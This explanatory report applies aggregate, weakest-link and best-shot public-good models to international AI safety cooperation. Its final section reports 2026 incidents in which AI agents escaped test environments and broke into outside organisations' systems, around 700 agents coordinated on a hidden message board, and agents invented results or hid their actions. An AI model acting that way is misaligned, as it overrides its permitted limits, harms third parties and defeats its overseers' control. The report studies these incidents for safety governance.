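# Aggregate, weakest-link and best-shot models of international AI safety collaboration

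## Three ways that national safety efforts combine

The aggregate, weakest-link and best-shot models describe how the separate efforts of countries or companies combine into the level of safety that all of them get. Economists developed the models for problems such as flood defence and disease control, and writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed them. In the aggregate model, the level of safety depends on the total of all contributions. In the weakest-link model it depends on the smallest contribution, and in the best-shot model on the largest. A government with money to spend on AI safety (preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems) would fund almost any useful work under the aggregate model, help the country with the poorest safeguards under the weakest-link model, and fund the most promising research team under the best-shot model.

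### Public goods and free riding

A public good has two properties. Nobody can keep others from benefiting from it, and one person's use leaves no less for everyone else. Ocean fish stocks lack the second property, since a fish that one boat lands is gone for the others. An academic journal lacks the first, since the publisher can lock out anyone who has not paid. A global public good benefits people in all countries. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples, and ask whether AI safety is another.

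AI safety is in one sense a public good, because reducing the chance of a catastrophe from an uncontrolled AI system reduces it for everyone, including people in countries that spent nothing on the problem. But the computing power and skilled researchers needed to make AI safe are scarce, and a company can keep a testing method secret. Blomquist and colleagues therefore separate the good, safe and controllable AI, from the tools that produce it, which may be private property.

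Free riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a testing programme would cost one country 10 million dollars and reduce risk by an amount worth 4 million to each of five countries, itself included. The total benefit is 20 million, so the programme is well worth its cost. But the country that pays ends up 6 million worse off, while the other four each gain 4 million without paying anything. If each government considers only its own costs and benefits, none of them will start the programme.

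Companies face the same problem. A developer pays for a safety measure out of its own profits, but much of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may therefore supply too little safety. Some safety measures do pay for themselves, because developers lose customers when their products are unsafe. Any shortfall comes from the benefits that developers cannot charge for.

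A national government can tax people to pay for public goods and order industries to stop polluting. There is no world government to supply a global public good or to enforce an agreement to supply it, as the economist Scott Barrett wrote in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Any arrangement between countries therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must have its own reasons to keep it.

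A few companies and states build the most capable AI models, and there is a straightforward moral case for holding them responsible for what they build. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a public good for the whole world to provide could blur that responsibility. Whether the label should blur it depends on whose efforts make a difference to safety, which an aggregation rule specifies.

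### Sum, minimum and maximum

An aggregation rule turns separate contributions into the level of the good that everyone gets. Write xᵢ for the contribution of country i, n for the number of countries, and X for the resulting level of safety. The three rules are then:

- Aggregate: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian (2004) illustrates the reliability of computer systems with a city defending itself against attack. In the simplest case, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the total work of all the builders. A lazy builder weakens it a little, and an energetic one can make up the difference. In the second case, each builder is in charge of one stretch of the wall, and the height varies from place to place. The attackers will come over at the lowest point,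 so building higher anywhere else doesn't help. In the third case, the city has several complete walls, perhaps one inside another, and only the highest matters, so work on the lower ones adds no protection.

Suppose three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1 units of effort, and one of them then adds another unit. The effect on overall safety depends on the rule for combining their efforts.

| Contributions | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
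|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 6, 3, 1 (the leader adds one) | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 5, 4, 1 (the middle country adds one) | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 5, 3, 2 (the laggard adds one) | 10 | 2 | 5 |

If global safety depends on the sum of national efforts, extra effort counts equally whichever country makes it. If it depends on the minimum, extra effort helps only when it comes from the country doing the least, and if it depends on the maximum, only when it comes from the country doing the most. Extra effort by a country in the middle adds nothing in either of these last two cases, which is awkward for the many countries that have some expertise in AI but no leading developer.

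Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, write that pure cases are uncommon among real international problems. They describe a softer weaker-link form, in which the smallest contribution counts most, the next smallest somewhat less, and so on, as in the eradication of crop pests. In the better-shot form, the largest contribution counts most and the next largest somewhat less, as with the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines, where the second-best effort still did some good.

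Varian also notes that many systems mix the rules. The formulas require a common unit of effort, which AI safety does not have; nobody knows, for example, how many hours of testing equal one well-drafted law. The rules are useful for seeing where an extra contribution would help, but much less useful for computing a level of safety.

### From a dike to AI

Economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what people provide. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this rule with two others, the minimum and the maximum, and described when each tends to arise. The minimum applies where every member of a community has, in effect, a veto over the total, like the links of a chain. His example, which Arce and Sandler retell, is a circular island whose inhabitants each maintain part of the dike. The sea comes in at the lowest part and floods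 everyone. The maximum applies where there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anybody's effort might win it. Hirshleifer also found that the rule changes the temptation to leave the work to others. Compared with the sum, he found less underprovision under the minimum and more under the maximum.

Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), applied the scheme to problems between states and gave a chapter each to "single best efforts", "weakest links" and "aggregate efforts". Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, places the three on a spectrum according to how many countries have to cooperate. One country could make the whole planet safer by building a system to deflect an asteroid, whereas polio eradication needs every country. Smallpox eradication also needed every country, and according to the Task Force that published Barrett's earlier chapter, it may have succeeded only because of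 a break in Sudan's long civil war.

Aggregate efforts lie in between, and Barrett's examples are protecting the ozone layer and the climate. Every country's emissions count, but a small country such as Monaco could do nothing about climate change with almost no effect on the atmosphere.

Protecting the ozone layer and protecting the climate follow the same aggregation rule, but the treaties on them fared very differently. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts ozone-destroying chemicals, imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only 38 wealthy countries and let more than 150 others free-ride. Barrett attributes the difference to these incentives. Anomaly replies that they are only part of the explanation, because industry had cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals but nothing comparable for fossil fuels. Whether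 cooperation succeeds therefore depends on the agreement's design and the cost of complying, as well as on the aggregation rule.

The idea reached AI through the wider literature on collective action. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, found that much writing on AI races and cooperation made little use of existing social science. For any AI problem, they consider whether individual and collective interests diverge, whether people can exclude others from the good or use it up, and whether the outcome depends on a single actor or some combination of actors. The last of these is a rough version of the aggregation question. They doubt that regulation, markets or self-organisation alone could handle every AI problem, and favour a mixture.

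Blomquist and colleagues made the three-way split explicit four years later. They give it three short paragraphs and present the approaches as parts of one strategy:

- Under aggregate efforts they place the joint development of standards for assessing safety. Their comparison is with the control of ozone-destroying chemicals, which required both the producing and the consuming nations.
- Under the weakest link they place basic safety capabilities and monitoring in all jurisdictions where anyone develops or deploys AI. The comparison here is disease surveillance, since an outbreak can begin in one place and then cross borders.
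- Under the single best shot they place fundamental advances in robustness (a system's ability to keep working properly under strange or hostile conditions) or in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Once somebody had made such an advance, others could put it to use around the world.

The paper suggests which measures "could" or "might" fit each rule, but it does not test whether they behave as the rule predicts.

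### Sorting is a judgement

Standards show how debatable these classifications can be. Blomquist and colleagues want broad participation in standards partly to prevent "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move to places with lighter rules. But that is a weakest-link concern, because if one lax jurisdiction is enough to shelter a dangerous project, strict standards everywhere else give little protection.

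There is still a case for treating safety standards as an aggregate effort. Writing a good standard depends on pooled expertise, so drafting may follow the sum of countries' efforts even if adoption follows the minimum. Relocation also doesn't always create a weakest-link problem. When a factory moves abroad to escape an emissions limit, its emissions still just add to the world total. A developer that moves abroad to escape a safety standard creates a weakest-link problem only if it alone can set the level of danger for everyone, and people disagree about whether AI is like that.

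Incident reports and red teaming are a clearer example of efforts that add up. An incident report is a record of an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, shared so that others can learn from it. Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. A new report or round of testing from any country can add to what everyone knows. The rest of this report uses these two activities as its example of the aggregate model. Its example of the weakest-link model is guardrails in every country, meaning minimum measures such as testing before release, refusal of dangerous requests, monitoring and security. Its example of the best-shot model is one research breakthrough that everyone can use, although sharing is complicated because some safety research also makes AI systems more capable.

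### The Venice recommendations

A real set of proposals is harder to sort into the three models than a list of examples. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the third session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which contains three recommendations.

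One recommendation is for emergency preparedness agreements, under which an international body would ensure that states adopt "a minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures", including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response. This closely matches the weakest-link model. States could enforce the minimum by making access to their markets conditional on compliance, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions. But the recommendation also includes incident reporting, which fits the aggregate model because a country that reported nothing would leave a gap in the common record without making other countries' reports worthless.

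The proposed safety assurance framework also looks like a weakest-link measure, but with fewer links. Before deploying a model above a certain level of capability, a developer would have to give its national authorities a safety case, a quantitative analysis good enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Models well below that level would need only limited testing. The links are therefore the frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models, and a country without one has little to do for now. IDAIS would let national frameworks vary so long as states recognise one another's. This is risky under a weakest-link model, because the loosest framework that the others agree to recognise sets the level of safety for all.

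The remaining recommendation, for independent research on safety and verification, has features of both the best-shot and aggregate models. Verification here means techniques that let a state check whether a developer's safety claims, or another state's, are true. One team's good method could serve everybody, so a single discovery may matter most, but the funding is aggregate. The signatories want research around the world, paid for by many governments and philanthropists, with funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* printed a version at the time that put the target at a third. The signatories want to spread the work to secure independence and trust. A government is unlikely to rely on an inspection method that only its rival has examined, so even a brilliant method needs testers in several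 countries before those countries can make much use of it with one another.

One of the statement's longer-term aims is an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. This does not fit neatly under any of the three rules, because states would have to refrain from doing something, while the other proposals call for them to supply something. Barrett covered such agreements in a separate chapter on mutual restraint.

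## Who contributes under each model, in theory and in experiments

The sum, minimum and maximum rules determine where an extra unit of effort would help. Whether anyone will supply it depends on how much each party values safety and what the effort costs. Economists have worked out what self-interested parties would do under each rule and have paid students to play the resulting games. Experimental results differ most from theory under the weakest-link rule, where everyone can cooperate in theory but large groups of students mostly fail to.

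### Three countries and one formula

Varian supposes that party i chooses its effort xᵢ to make the following as large as possible:

vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ

Here vᵢ is what a working system is worth to the party, and cᵢ is its cost per unit of effort. F is the sum, minimum or maximum of everyone's efforts, and P(F) is the chance that the system holds. P rises with F, but by less and less. A party therefore adds effort until a little more would cost it more than the extra safety is worth.

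In a simple example, three countries, A, B and C, value safety at 10, 4 and 2 (in billions of dollars, say), and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. The chance of safety is P = 1 − e^(−F), which is 63% with one unit of F, 86% with two and 95% with three. For country i, which values safety at vᵢ, the marginal benefit of F is vᵢe^(−F), which falls to the unit cost of 1 when F = ln vᵢ. Acting alone, A would therefore choose an effort of 2.30, B 1.39 and C 0.69, giving chances of safety of 90%, 75% and 50%.

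Each country, though, has to consider what the others will do. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no country gains by changing only its own.

### The sum: the keenest country pays

Under the sum, A supplies 2.30 and the others supply nothing. With P already at 90%, one more unit of effort would be worth less than 0.4 to B and would cost it 1. If B contributed anyway, A would cut its own effort by the same amount, because A wants a total of 2.30 whoever provides it. Varian proves more generally that the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. This result is extreme partly because each unit of effort costs the same as the last. If each additional unit cost A more, B and C might contribute too.

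A ignores the benefit to the other two countries, so it does too little. Safety is worth 16 to the three countries together, and the effort that maximises their combined payoff is 2.77, which would raise the chance of safety from 90% to 94%. The country doing the work may also not be the one that can do it at the lowest cost. If C could supply effort at half the cost, it would be the lowest-cost provider, but A would still do everything because it would still have the highest ratio of value to cost.

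Safety can fall further when the parties choose in turn. If A could commit to doing nothing before B and C chose, B would supply 1.39 and the chance of safety would fall to 75%. A's payoff would be 7.50, compared with the 6.70 it gets by doing the work itself. Varian finds that when two parties' efforts add up, moving in turn never produces more safety than moving at the same time, and sometimes produces less.

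### The weakest link: no free riding, but little safety

Under the weakest-link rule, any effort above the lowest is wasted. Each country therefore matches the lowest effort among the others, up to the level it would choose alone. Any common effort from 0 to 0.69 is an equilibrium. If A and B expect C to supply 0.3, they supply 0.3, and C has no reason to drop to 0.2 because that would reduce its own safety. Zero is an equilibrium because no country gains by contributing alone. The upper limit of 0.69 is the effort C would choose for itself, so the chance of safety is at most 50%.

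All three countries prefer 0.69 to anything lower, but above that point their interests conflict. In a correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer compares the range between two parties' preferred levels to a bargain in which one can gain only at the other's expense. The best common effort for the three countries together is 1.67, which gives an 81% chance of safety. C would then contribute 1.67 for a benefit worth 1.63 to it, a net loss, whereas its payoff at 0.69 was 0.31.

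The 81% is lower than the 94% that is best under the sum. Under the weakest link, every country has to make the effort, so raising the level by one unit takes 3 units of effort instead of 1. Varian shows that this always makes the best achievable reliability lower under the weakest link.

These three countries fall 31 percentage points short of the best level under the weakest link and only 4 points short under the sum, which seems to contradict Hirshleifer's finding that underprovision is milder under the weakest link. But they also value safety very differently. If each valued it at 5, they would reach 80% under the sum, when 93% would be best. Under the weakest link, each would want an effort of 1.61, which is also the best level for the group, so there need be no shortfall, because nobody can cut back and still enjoy the safety that others provide. Hirshleifer uses this to explain why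 people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

So the weakest-link rule removes the temptation to free-ride, but it can't make a country want more safety. In the example, C limits its effort because it doesn't think more would be worth the money, not because it is exploiting the others.

### Best shot: two countries can each wait for the other

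Under best shot, one equilibrium has A supplying 2.30 and the others nothing, with a 90% chance of safety. Another has B alone supplying 1.39, with a 75% chance. In the second, A would like more safety, but it cannot top up B's effort as it could under the sum. It would have to make a complete effort of its own, at a cost of 2.30, which would leave it with 6.70 instead of the 7.50 it gets by relying on B.

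Varian's short treatment of best shot omits this second equilibrium. He calls the case equivalent to the sum and says only the party with the highest ratio of value to cost will contribute. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves that there is one equilibrium for each "potentially active" player, meaning one whose preferred effort is large enough that nobody else would rather step in. In the example, A steps in whenever the chance of safety would otherwise be below 67%. This rules out C as sole provider, since C would stop at 50%, but not B.

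The efforts and chances of safety under the three rules are as follows.

| Rule | Efforts of A, B and C in equilibrium | Chance of safety | Chance that would be best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.30, 0, 0 | 90% | 94% |
| Weakest link | All equal, anywhere from 0 to 0.69 | 0 to 50% | 81% |
| Best shot, A provides | 2.30, 0, 0 | 90% | 94% |
| Best shot, B provides | 0, 1.39, 0 | 75% | 94% |

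In the example, underprovision is worse under best shot than under the sum, as Hirshleifer claims, only if B ends up as the provider. Each player has a reason to hold back, because each does better if the other provides. A gets 7.50 if B provides and 6.70 if it provides itself, while B gets 3.60 if A provides and 1.61 if it provides itself.

The problem is harder when the parties are alike, because none of them is the natural provider. Arce and Sandler give a better-shot example with two identical players, in which one supplies two units and earns 5 while the other supplies one unit and earns 7. They call this the "curse of symmetry", a phrase from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. If each player decides by a private coin toss, neither may do the work. Arce and Sandler suggest that an international institution could send each party a signal about its role, with the signals designed so that every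 party gains from following them.

### More parties

Adding countries can raise the outcome under the sum and lower it under the weakest link. A fourth country that valued safety at only 1.2 would leave the sum outcome at 90% but cut the weakest-link ceiling from 50% to 17%. A fourth country that valued safety at 20 would raise the sum outcome to 95% and leave the weakest-link ceiling at 50%. Varian makes the same point with parties whose costs differ at random. With more parties, the lowest cost is likely to be lower and the highest cost higher, so systems become more reliable under the sum and less reliable under the weakest link.

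Under best shot, a newcomer that values safety highly is useful even if it never contributes. The newcomer that values safety at 20 would contribute if the chance of safety were otherwise below 80%. B could then no longer be the sole provider, and the outcome would be at least 90%. Either A or the newcomer could still be the sole provider, and each would prefer that the other did it.

The results differ if all the parties are identical. Varian finds that under the sum, total effort stays the same as the group grows, but the shortfall increases because the best level of effort rises as more people benefit. Under the weakest link, he finds no shortfall for a group of any size, provided that the group settles on the best of its many equilibria. He thinks this is natural to expect, since everyone prefers that equilibrium.

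Cornes and Hartley give a theoretical reason to doubt it. They study rules slightly softer than the strict minimum, under which one player's extra effort still helps a little, and then make those rules progressively stricter. With identical players, each softer game has only one equilibrium, and it doesn't approach the best equilibrium of the strict game. For example, if players have an income of 10 and give equal weight to private spending and the public good, each contributes 5 in the best weakest-link equilibrium. In the softer games, each player's equilibrium contribution approaches 3.3 with two players and 0.9 with ten. When everyone contributes the same amount, one player's extra unit raises the public good by only about one unit divided by the number of players, so the incentive to go first weakens as the group grows.

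### Paying the weakest link

A country that wants more safety than the weakest link provides can pay for the difference. In the best equilibrium without payments, all three countries supply 0.69. If A offers to pay for 0.69 of effort in C on top of C's own, B is willing to raise its effort to 1.39, its preferred level, and A matches it. The minimum doubles to 1.39 and the chance of safety rises from 50% to 75%. A pays 0.69 for C's extra effort and 0.69 more for its own, but its payoff still rises from 4.31 to 5.42. B's payoff rises from 1.31 to 1.61 and C's from 0.31 to 0.81.

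A has to make its help conditional on C keeping up its own effort. If A gives C 0.69 of effort unconditionally, C has all the safety measures it wants and can stop contributing its own. The minimum then stays at 0.69, and A is left with 3.61, less than it had before it tried to help. A therefore needs some way to check C's own effort, which may be difficult if that effort consists of something like careful supervision.

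A also has no reason to raise the minimum above 1.39. Doing so would mean paying for B as well as C, and each further unit would cost A about 3 and bring it no more than 2.5. The minimum therefore stays below 1.67, the level that would be best for the group.

Payments can help under the best-shot model too. Cornes and Hartley describe two players with incomes of 8 each, either of whom might end up as the sole provider, contributing 4. If the player who expects to provide gives the other 4 units of income, the recipient becomes the only possible provider, which settles who will contribute, and the contribution rises to 6. The giver's payoff rises from 16 to 24 and the recipient's from 32 to 36.

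### Why a standard of care suits the weakest link

Within a country, the law can push parties towards the best level of effort. Varian finds that when a system's reliability depends on total effort, it is enough to make the party with the lowest cost of effort pay for everyone's losses if the system fails. Strict liability, which makes that party compensate the others however careful it was, also works in his simplest case. The others then no longer care whether the system fails, so they make no effort, but none is needed from them.

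In the weakest-link model, everyone's effort is necessary, but a party that was fully compensated for its losses would have no reason to make an effort. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule. A court sets a level of due care, and if the system fails, any party that fell short of that level has to pay for the others' losses, while the rest owe nothing.

Suppose a court set due care at 1.67 in the three-country example and A and B complied. C could save 0.98 by stopping at 0.69, but it would then face a 50% chance of owing the other two a combined 14, so it would do better to comply. No country would go beyond 1.67, because doing so alone wouldn't raise the lowest effort. Varian adds that the low-effort equilibria remain under this rule. The standard also helps by giving all the parties the same level to expect of one another.

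If C is a country, it may not have to obey any court. Its payoff is 0.31 at an effort of 0.69 and slightly below zero at 1.67, so it would reject the standard unless paid to accept it or threatened with something worse.

### What happens in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules, expecting the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under best shot. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory under every rule. When players submitted sealed bids at the same time, they only partly reached the ideal.

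The order of moves matters a great deal under the weakest-link model. Players who choose at the same time have to guess how much effort the others will make. A player who moves first knows that the others will match its effort, up to the level they want for themselves, so it has no reason to settle for a poor equilibrium.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) showed that people in large groups can badly misjudge what the others will do. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes their design. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone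 chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

Efforts varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72% of the players had dropped to an effort of 1. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% had chosen 7. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% of players dropped to 1 within five rounds. Crawford concludes that the players understood their incentives but were unsure what the others would do.

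Pairs did much better. When the same two students played together throughout, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, efforts showed no clear trend.

Choosing 7 is much riskier in a large group than in a pair. Compared with choosing 1, it earns a player 60 cents more if all the others choose 7 and 60 cents less if any of them chooses 1, so it is a good bet only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. If each of them is 95% likely to choose 7 and otherwise chooses 1, that chance is 95% in a pair but only 46% in a group of 16. A sensible player in the larger group therefore chooses 1, even though almost everyone is willing to cooperate.

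### Uncertain targets and promises

Players in this game knew exactly what a given effort would achieve. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, removed some of that knowledge. They put 580 students in Vienna into groups of 10 and gave each student 20 tokens. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to give at least a target number of tokens. Under the sum rule, the group's total had to reach ten times that target. If a group fell short, each member lost 15 euros. The target was either 15, a random number from 14 to 16, or a random number from 10 to 20. Before contributing, players could make a non-binding promise of how much they would give.

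| Target per player | Average chance of success, weakest link | Average chance of success, sum |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 60% |
| 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

When the target was known, the weakest-link groups did better than the groups whose contributions were summed. Everyone in a weakest-link group could see how much to give and that giving less would make the whole group fail. When the target was uncertain, the weakest-link groups' success fell sharply, while the differences in the summed groups' results were too small to be statistically significant.

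Theory had predicted the opposite. Under the sum with the widest uncertainty, the only equilibrium in which everyone gives the same amount is at zero. Under the weakest link, any common contribution from 10 to 20 is an equilibrium, but having so many equilibria also means players can fail to coordinate on the same one. Average contributions barely changed when the target became uncertain. The damage came from a few people, since 5% of the players in the most uncertain weakest-link treatment gave nothing. At that rate, about 40% of random groups of ten will contain at least one such player.

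Promises helped under both rules. Without communication, only 30% of groups succeeded under either rule when the target was known, and the chance of success in the most uncertain weakest-link treatment was 2%. Most of the improvement depends on people keeping their promises, which varied between experiments. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg had earlier run a similar experiment under the sum rule, in which success fell from 80% with a known target to 7% with an uncertain one. Carlsson and colleagues point out that the players in that experiment promised about as much as theirs did but gave only about half of what they promised. They suspect, but cannot be sure, that practice rounds had taught those players that promises were unreliable.

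### Choosing whom to deal with

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, found a much stronger remedy: letting players choose their partners. They used the same payoffs as Van Huyck and colleagues, in groups of 8 and 24 students at Maastricht University, over 30 rounds. Players could choose their partners in half of the treatments. Two players interacted only if both agreed, and the lowest effort that counted for a player was the lowest among that player's partners. Players with fewer partners earned proportionately less, so rejecting someone usually meant giving up some earnings.

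In groups of 8, the lowest effort averaged 2.93 when everyone had to play with everyone, and 6.27 when players could choose whom to play with. The difference was larger in groups of 24. When everyone had to play together, at least one player in every group chose an effort of 1 in every round. When players could choose their partners, the lowest effort averaged 5.41, and nearly all players chose 7 from the ninth round on.

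Players achieved this by shutting out those who did little. A player rejected another in the next round 0.6% of the time if the other had matched or exceeded the player's effort, and 38.5% of the time if the other had done less and was also the player's worst partner. After a rejection of this second kind, about 72% of the rejected players raised their effort, and the others then took them back. In the large groups, only 59% of possible partnerships were active in the third round, but at least 97% were from the eleventh round on. Slightly more than half of these rejections reduced the rejecting player's immediate earnings.

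Excluding a player in this game puts pressure on low contributors and protects everyone else, because the excluded player's low effort no longer counts against them. Exclusion doesn't offer that protection for a global public good. If one country's negligence can cause a worldwide disaster, countries that refuse to trade with it are still exposed. Trade sanctions could still apply pressure, but it isn't clear that pressure alone would be enough. *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), the published version of the experiment, adds that choosing partners helps even when exclusion does not materially affect the person excluded, which suggests that protection, or simple disapproval, accounts for some of the effect.

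Other remedies have had more modest results. In experiments reviewed by Riedl and colleagues, lower costs or higher rewards improved coordination in groups of four, while communication and leadership worked reliably only in very small groups. Roberto Weber started with small groups and added players slowly. Groups of up to nine then stayed above the lowest effort level, although they rarely reached the highest.

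### Students and states

Cooperation among students playing for a few dollars can fail for a reason that would also apply to governments. In the weakest-link experiments, nobody gained by doing less than the others and everyone knew the payoffs, but large groups still ended up with the worst outcome. A government that wants a safe world could hold back on costly safeguards because it doubts that every other government will adopt them. The experiments also give some reason to prefer a precise common target to a vague one, and to let parties see one another's commitments before they act.

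These experiments are much less useful for predicting how often states would succeed. The students who played couldn't send inspectors, negotiate for five years or offer aid, as states can. The players were also identical, whereas states differ widely in wealth and in how much they worry about a given danger. Carlsson and colleagues note that such differences might make payments between parties necessary in the weakest-link model even when the target is certain. The players were not rivals either, unlike those in models of AI races.

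Some differences between students and states may help states coordinate. Governments decide through committees and ministries, and Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment in which five teams coordinated better than five individuals. They also cite one in which Danish participants in groups of up to six were more likely to reach the best outcome, so results from one country's students may not even carry over to another's.

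The experiments are probably most useful for what they show about the number of players. If any country in the world can lower everyone's safety, the groups of 16 and 24 are the closer comparison, though they are still far too small. If only the few states with frontier developers can do so, the better comparison is the pairs who played together repeatedly.

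## The aggregate model: shared incident reports and red teaming

Under the aggregate model, one more incident report or round of red teaming helps everybody, even if half the world contributes nothing. Nobody has to wait for others to act, and countries without a leading developer can still make useful contributions. The model's best-known weakness is free riding, but several incidents in 2026 exposed other weaknesses that simply adding up contributions doesn't capture.

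### Many flaws and many testers

Suppose a new model has 100 serious flaws, and each tester independently has a 30% chance of finding each one. One tester finds about 30 flaws. A second also finds about 30, but about 9 are already on the first tester's list, so the two together find about 51. Three testers find about 66, and ten find about 97. In general, n testers find a share of about 1 − 0.7ⁿ of the flaws.

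This is the same curve as the chance of safety in the three-country example, P = 1 − e^(−F), with each tester adding about 0.36 to F. The testers' efforts add up, but each new tester finds fewer new flaws than the one before, and the tenth finds only about one. A weak tester who finds only 10% of flaws would still catch three or four of the 34 that three better testers had missed.

Only one tester needs to find a given flaw, but testers' contributions add up across many flaws because each tester misses different ones. Pooling is therefore most valuable when the danger comes from a large number of separate flaws. If it comes mainly from one flaw that is very hard to find, a single brilliant tester may be more useful than a hundred average ones, and the problem begins to resemble the best-shot model.

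### Dividing up the work

The 97% figure depends on testers searching independently. Ten institutes that ran the same English questions through the same software would find much the same flaws. They can avoid this by dividing up languages, risks and methods. One institute might test whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili, another whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon, and a third whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) stays within its instructions.

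Under the simple formula, dividing the work does not by itself uncover more flaws. Ten testers who each put all their time into a different tenth of the flaws would find the same 97% as ten who each searched everywhere. Dividing the work helps when testers take the parts that suit their skills, because a native speaker or a biologist notices things that a generalist doesn't. Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and its members have divided up joint tests in this way. One exercise covered ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English.

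An outside body can also pool information that rival companies wouldn't share with one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents invented results, and others escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done.

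Testing and incident reporting also suit cooperation between rivals because they reveal relatively little. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols and incident response among the safety work that developers can clearly separate from making models more capable. There are exceptions, such as a detailed account of a security flaw, which could help an attacker.

### How one company's report led to another's discovery

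Others can learn from an incident only after somebody has noticed it, reported it and worked out why it happened. People who run similar systems then have to hear about it and change something. In July 2026, news of one incident led to the discovery of three others within three days.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. Agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI made this public on 21 July. Two days later, its competitor Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own tests.

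Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and, by 24 July, had identified three incidents in which Claude broke into an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April. In the most serious, Claude obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had noticed anything.

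The two companies' incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the company and an outside partner, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look for problems, even though the fault Anthropic then found was different from the one OpenAI had described.

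This is the best evidence from 2026 for the aggregate model. The arithmetic above treats discoveries as independent, but here one discovery made others more likely, so the arithmetic may understate a report's value. Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records. It also built a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that detects and blocks attempts to escape from a test environment and alerts a human.

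In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in what the models were disposed to do. It later identified two recurring alignment problems: Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A developer that relied on the first account would check its network settings but not how it trained its models. A reporting system therefore has to circulate corrections as well as first reports.

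Useful contributions can come from outside the leading companies. Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, whose safety guardrails blocked much of the work. It then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### What the outside inquiry added

OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved, and three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Until then, there had appeared to be only one or two attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face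 in hacking incident* (2026).

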